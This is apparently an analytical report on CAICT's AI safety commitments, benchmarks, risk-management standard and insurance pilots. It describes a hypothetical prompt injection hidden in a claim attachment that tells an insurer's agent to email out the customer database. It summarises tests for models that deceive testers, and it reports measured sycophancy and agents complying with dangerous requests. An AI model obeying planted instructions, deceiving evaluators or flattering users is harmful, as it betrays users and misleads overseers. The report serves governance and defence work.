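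CAICT's total of 22 signatories to the 2024 Commitments is five more than the original 17. Zhang and colleagues also report five companies from outside the original 17, but say they signed the updated text. Both are probably describing the same five companies, and CAICT, which runs the scheme, should know which text they signed. If Zhang and colleagues are right, there was a second signing, and DeepSeek may have stayed out of it.

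The Framework is a set of seven commitments rather than a work plan, and its sponsors describe it as a code of conduct. It is unclear from CAICT's report whether DeepSeek was one of the 18 companies that made disclosures. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it didn't publish the results. This evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek abandoned its commitments, but it is hard to tell how well it has kept them.

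### Who has kept the Seoul promises

Every company that signed the Seoul Commitments promised to publish a safety framework, which makes the commitments easier to check on that point. The original signers' frameworks were due before the Paris summit in February 2025. When Zhipu joined, its chief executive spoke of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

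None of the three Chinese signers had published a framework by December 2025. Zhang and colleagues repeated that finding in June 2026, but their evidence dates from December, so it doesn't rule out a framework published in 2026. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

Five of the eight signers without a framework were from outside China. Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a company-by-company review by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, rated Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. It could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had carried out theirs.

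The institute's wider ratings are less useful for comparing countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades, but warned that its measures favour forms of self-governance that are less common in Chinese business. It also noted that China already regulates advanced AI and so relies less on voluntary promises. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, found major gaps in risk disclosure and safety frameworks at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and also at the American companies xAI and Meta.

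Anthropic weakened its detailed safety framework in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues take the change as a reason for China to write such requirements into regulation.

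## CAICT's safety tests and standards

CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018 and has run a dedicated safety benchmark since April 2024. Its published results mostly concern harmful content, data security, factual accuracy and code. They contain very little on whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control. CAICT also led the drafting of YD/T 7173-2026, a standard on managing AI risk that took effect on 1 November 2026. Companies mostly apply the standard to themselves.

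### From principles to instructions

CAICT traces its current advice to its 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. Its 2023 report on large models covered sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 study of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes. In December 2024, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) set out a routine for companies: set up governance, identify risks, assess them and respond. CAICT's January 2026 report broke this routine down into tasks for each stage of a system's life. CAICT wrote its latest publication, *中国的人工智能行业治理* (October 2026), with the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign policy think tank, to present China's approach to AI governance internationally.

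The January report tells developers to vet and clean their training data, set safety baselines at the design stage and train models to recognise unsafe requests. Before release, they should red-team the model and check it for hallucinations by comparing its answers with outside facts and with the user's input. Companies that install a model should test its settings, connected data and filters before launch. Once it is running, they should restrict access, watermark its output and monitor for incidents. For products that users may become emotionally attached to, they should also track signs of dependence, such as hours of use.

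Some of the advice concerns models that deceive their testers. CAICT describes tests that confuse a model about whether it is in training or in use, disguised tasks that draw out hidden abilities, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It credits these methods to Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and other outside groups, and doesn't report using them itself. It also concedes that current methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate, and that it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons.

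### How CAICT tests a model

The AI Safety Benchmark is a set of test questions that CAICT built through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations. The January report puts its size at over a million items. Testers can combine the questions with more than 20 attack methods, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker slips in instructions that override the developer's. The questions cover data security, social ethics and content that crosses official limits, and CAICT divides these into more than 30 types of risk. Scores are usually failure rates. The report doesn't explain who or what marks the answers.

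CAICT gives more detail on its tests of models that write code. Testers take fragments of real open-source projects, turn them into risky tasks and use prompt attacks to produce malicious instructions. The resulting set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and uses 13 attack methods. In July 2025, CAICT published grades for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's and two of DeepSeek's. According to ChinAI, one model's risk was "controllable", three models were low risk, nine medium and two high. ChinAI also reports that CAICT anonymised most of the results in its recap of the tests, so the totals give customers little help in choosing between Qwen and Zhipu.

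The most recent round, published on 5 November 2026, tested 26 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or principle. On average the models were sycophantic 9.4 percent of the time, and the worst was sycophantic 25.5 percent of the time, according to 钛媒体's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). The average is misleading because 14 models scored above 10 percent, 11 scored below 5 percent, and only one fell in between. Some developers evidently have this problem under control and others don't, so the models' names matter, but 钛媒体's brief summary omits them.

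CAICT also runs a voluntary assessment programme for companies. It planned to test the first batch of 2026 in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. The programme covers models as well as products, including AI smartphones and agents.

### Content, data and dangerous capabilities

CAICT's April 2024 round of tests covered violence, gender bias and "public order and morality". It also covered "anti-human inclinations" and a category that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights" and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* as "appeal for power". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that the last two items might reflect concern about loss of control. But they test what a model writes about humans or power, which is weak evidence of what it would do with access to a company's computers.

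Later rounds were narrower, and the one published in May 2025 covered only hallucination. All 15 models in CAICT's hallucination results failed more than 10 percent of the time. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark was shrinking but withdrew the claim when he found the code tests. Those tests come closest to measuring a dangerous capability, because malicious code can be used in cyberattacks.

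CAICT's 2025 revision of the benchmark added a "frontier" area alongside content, protection, applications and scenarios. The January report names this area but gives no results for it. So almost everything CAICT has published concerns content, data, reliability or code, and loss of control appears mainly in a few questions from 2024.

The lack of capability tests matters because refusal tests don't measure what a model could do without its safeguards. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a virus would pass a refusal test, even if it could help a user who removed its safeguards. This is a bigger problem for CAICT than it would be for a body that tested closed models, because many leading Chinese models are open, which makes their safeguards easier to remove.

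CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards, has evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The evaluation included cyber tasks and compared the model's abilities with those of an American model, partly using a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself to avoid questions the models might have seen in training. A rival government has its own reasons for publishing such a comparison, but readers at least know which model was tested.

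### Standard YD/T 7173-2026

The standard sets requirements for how companies manage risk in the AI systems they build or use. CAICT drafted it with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies, and MIIT approved it in July 2026. Like other YD/T standards, it is only recommended. It covers a company's organisation, procedures and technical protections. It also includes a method for assessing risk, a checklist and two kinds of report, one for the assessment and one for the response.

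Systems must be able to control risk in eight respects, three of which CAICT has explained in some detail (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*). For reliability, a system needs a way to align its output with intended goals and ethical norms. For transparency, it needs visible and hidden labels on generated content. For accountability, a company must set up audits that independently verify how the system runs and what it produces, and a channel for outside oversight.

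The other five are controllability, security, fairness, explainability and privacy. In ordinary use, controllability means that people can direct and stop a system, and security means that it withstands attack. Fairness means that it doesn't disadvantage groups without good reason, explainability means that people can understand why it reached a result, and privacy means that personal information is protected. A company could endorse all eight of these familiar aims without changing anything, so the checklist is more useful.

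It sorts risks into categories, lists possible sources of each and matches them with the controls a company should have. Under application services, for instance, the sources include failing to tell people what a model can't do, letting unlabelled false information spread widely, and processing personal data without consent.

The company's own development or operating departments then rate each risk they have found as low, medium, high or severe, based on its impact. A risk is low if it could cause a small financial loss or minor damage to an organisation's reputation, and severe if it could shut down critical business, leak critical data, seriously damage property or ruin the organisation's reputation.

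If a risk is unacceptable, meaning the company can't leave it as it is, the standard calls it a "hidden danger" (隐患), a term also used in Chinese workplace safety rules. The standard grades hidden dangers as major, moderate or general. This grade is separate from the risk level, which describes how much harm something could do.

In CAICT's examples, leaking one company's critical data is enough for the top level of the scale, so a model that could help cause an epidemic could be rated no higher. The scale suits a business that wants to protect its operations, but would be a poor tool for deciding which frontier models are too dangerous to release.

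### An AI agent that could leak critical data

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to read claims, look up customers' files and send replies. A claimant could hide text in an attachment telling the agent to email the entire customer database to an outside address.

The insurer's team would start from the checklist. The agent has access to every file when it needs only one, and nobody checks its outgoing messages. The team would record both as sources of risk and look up the matching controls.

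The customer database is critical to the business, so the team would rate the risk as severe. The insurer would then have to decide whether to accept the risk. It could hardly accept this one, so the leak would become a hidden danger. The natural grade would be "major", although 宋's account gives no rule for converting risk ratings into hidden danger grades.

In response, the insurer could let the agent open only the file of the customer it is answering, block messages to unknown addresses and have an employee approve anything containing personal data. The January report gives similar advice on restricting permissions. Engineers would then repeat the attack with new hidden instructions and add the results to the response report. An independent auditor should be able to check that report and the agent's records.

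The insurer makes most of these decisions. If the department that wants to launch the agent also rates its risks, it has a reason to call a leak unlikely and acceptable, and the risk would then never count as a hidden danger. A good audit could catch this, but 宋 doesn't specify who should carry it out, or require the insurer to switch off the agent while fixing the problem.

The standard had been in force for only five weeks by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect. CAICT plans trials in finance, healthcare and other sectors.

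### Insurance and the shelf life of a test

Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told a finance forum in Beijing on 20 October 2026 that AI risk was moving from "saying the wrong thing" to "doing the wrong thing" and had begun to cause real economic losses. He argued that safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level but never eliminate it, and that insurance can turn the remaining risk into a cost companies can plan for. According to 凤凰网's *信通院副院长敖立：AI风险正从“说错话”向“做错事”转变，已造成实质经济损失* (2026), he also described how CAICT had begun to put this into practice.

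CAICT works with the insurer PICC and the property business of the reinsurer China Re. For insurers, it describes each risk by what would trigger a loss, how often losses would occur and how severe they would be. Ao said that since September, CAICT and PICC had taken one company's "digital employee", an AI agent, from risk assessment to an application for liability cover. They had also arranged how to monitor the agent during the policy and establish the cause of any loss. He didn't report any claims, so the pilot has yet to show whether CAICT's assessments predict losses.

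Ao also said that models' behaviour changes so quickly from version to version that a single assessment can't establish their long-term safety. This applies to CAICT's own certificates. If a company passes in July and updates its model in August, its customers may be relying on a test of a version they no longer use. CAICT already tells companies to reassess risk after a major change. It could likewise tie each certificate to a model version and require a new test after an update.

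CAICT's benchmark is broad, with separate rounds on hallucination, code and sycophancy, but a buyer can't tell from one round on each subject whether a model is getting safer. Nor can a buyer tell this from Yu's 15 to 30 percent figure.

Tests also need to change as AI models move from producing words to taking actions. Arena, a US company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests in a sealed test environment and ran each request five times. On average, the models complied in about 15 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Over five attempts, 28.8 percent of requests succeeded at least once. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model took some action before finally refusing, so a tester who read only the final answer would have counted the case as a pass.

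Arena also named the models it tested. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4 percent of runs and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2 percent. CAICT has begun to move towards this kind of testing, as its 2026 programme includes automated safety tests for agents.

Two of Ao's other points count against relying on the benchmark for insurance. He said insurers can't price policies directly from general benchmarks and fragmentary data. He also warned that a flaw in one underlying model could cause harm across many industries and regions at once. An insurer with a hundred clients in different businesses might then face a hundred claims on the same day. To avoid that, it needs to know which model each client uses and how that model performed, which it can't learn from anonymous results.

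### Can CAICT test its own industry impartially?

CAICT runs the AIIA's secretariat, drafts standards with companies and tests their products. Combining these jobs is useful because people who run tests know which requirements a laboratory can measure, and people who talk to developers every week hear about new problems early. CAICT's position also helps it get companies to take part, which may be why its benchmark has had more regular updates than the other Chinese benchmarks that Ding reviewed. The obvious alternatives also have conflicts of interest. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, both develops and evaluates models.

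CAICT also publishes unflattering results. It rated 11 of the 15 models in its code tests medium or high risk. In a test with Ant Group, it named DeepSeek's R1 and reported finding sensitive material in 6 percent of the model's reasoning.

But the R1 test also shows how closely CAICT's testing partners are tied to the companies being tested. Ant and DeepSeek both signed the 2024 Commitments, so one signatory was helping to test another. The January report thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their guidance and support, and Alibaba's models made up more than half of those in the code tests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part in CAICT's evaluations largely because a good score helps them sell their products. If CAICT published results that embarrassed them, fewer might volunteer next time. Keeping the results anonymous reduces that risk, but it also prevents readers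 from learning which products failed.

There is no evidence that CAICT has changed a result to please a company, but company influence over which risks it tests for would be harder to detect. If companies help decide which risks belong in a standard, and CAICT then tests for those risks, a risk that no participant wanted to discuss can be missing from both the standard and the tests. This could explain the lack of published results on dangerous capabilities, but so could MIIT's priorities or the difficulty of designing such tests.

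Outside checks would help more than splitting CAICT up, and China has started to build some. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that officials began work on a separate safety benchmark in July 2026. The technology site ITBear says the national industrial information security centre is behind it. In September, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. At the same time, an official from the internet regulator's technical centre said that routine expert testing for poisoned data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards was still lacking, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

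CAICT could make its tests easier to trust by publishing each model's name and version with its score, and by letting another laboratory repeat a sample of the tests with new questions. Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies, and nine of those 31 had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). If CAICT had named all 26 models in its November sycophancy test, it would have published results for almost as many models in one round as SemiAnalysis found in nearly six years of releases.
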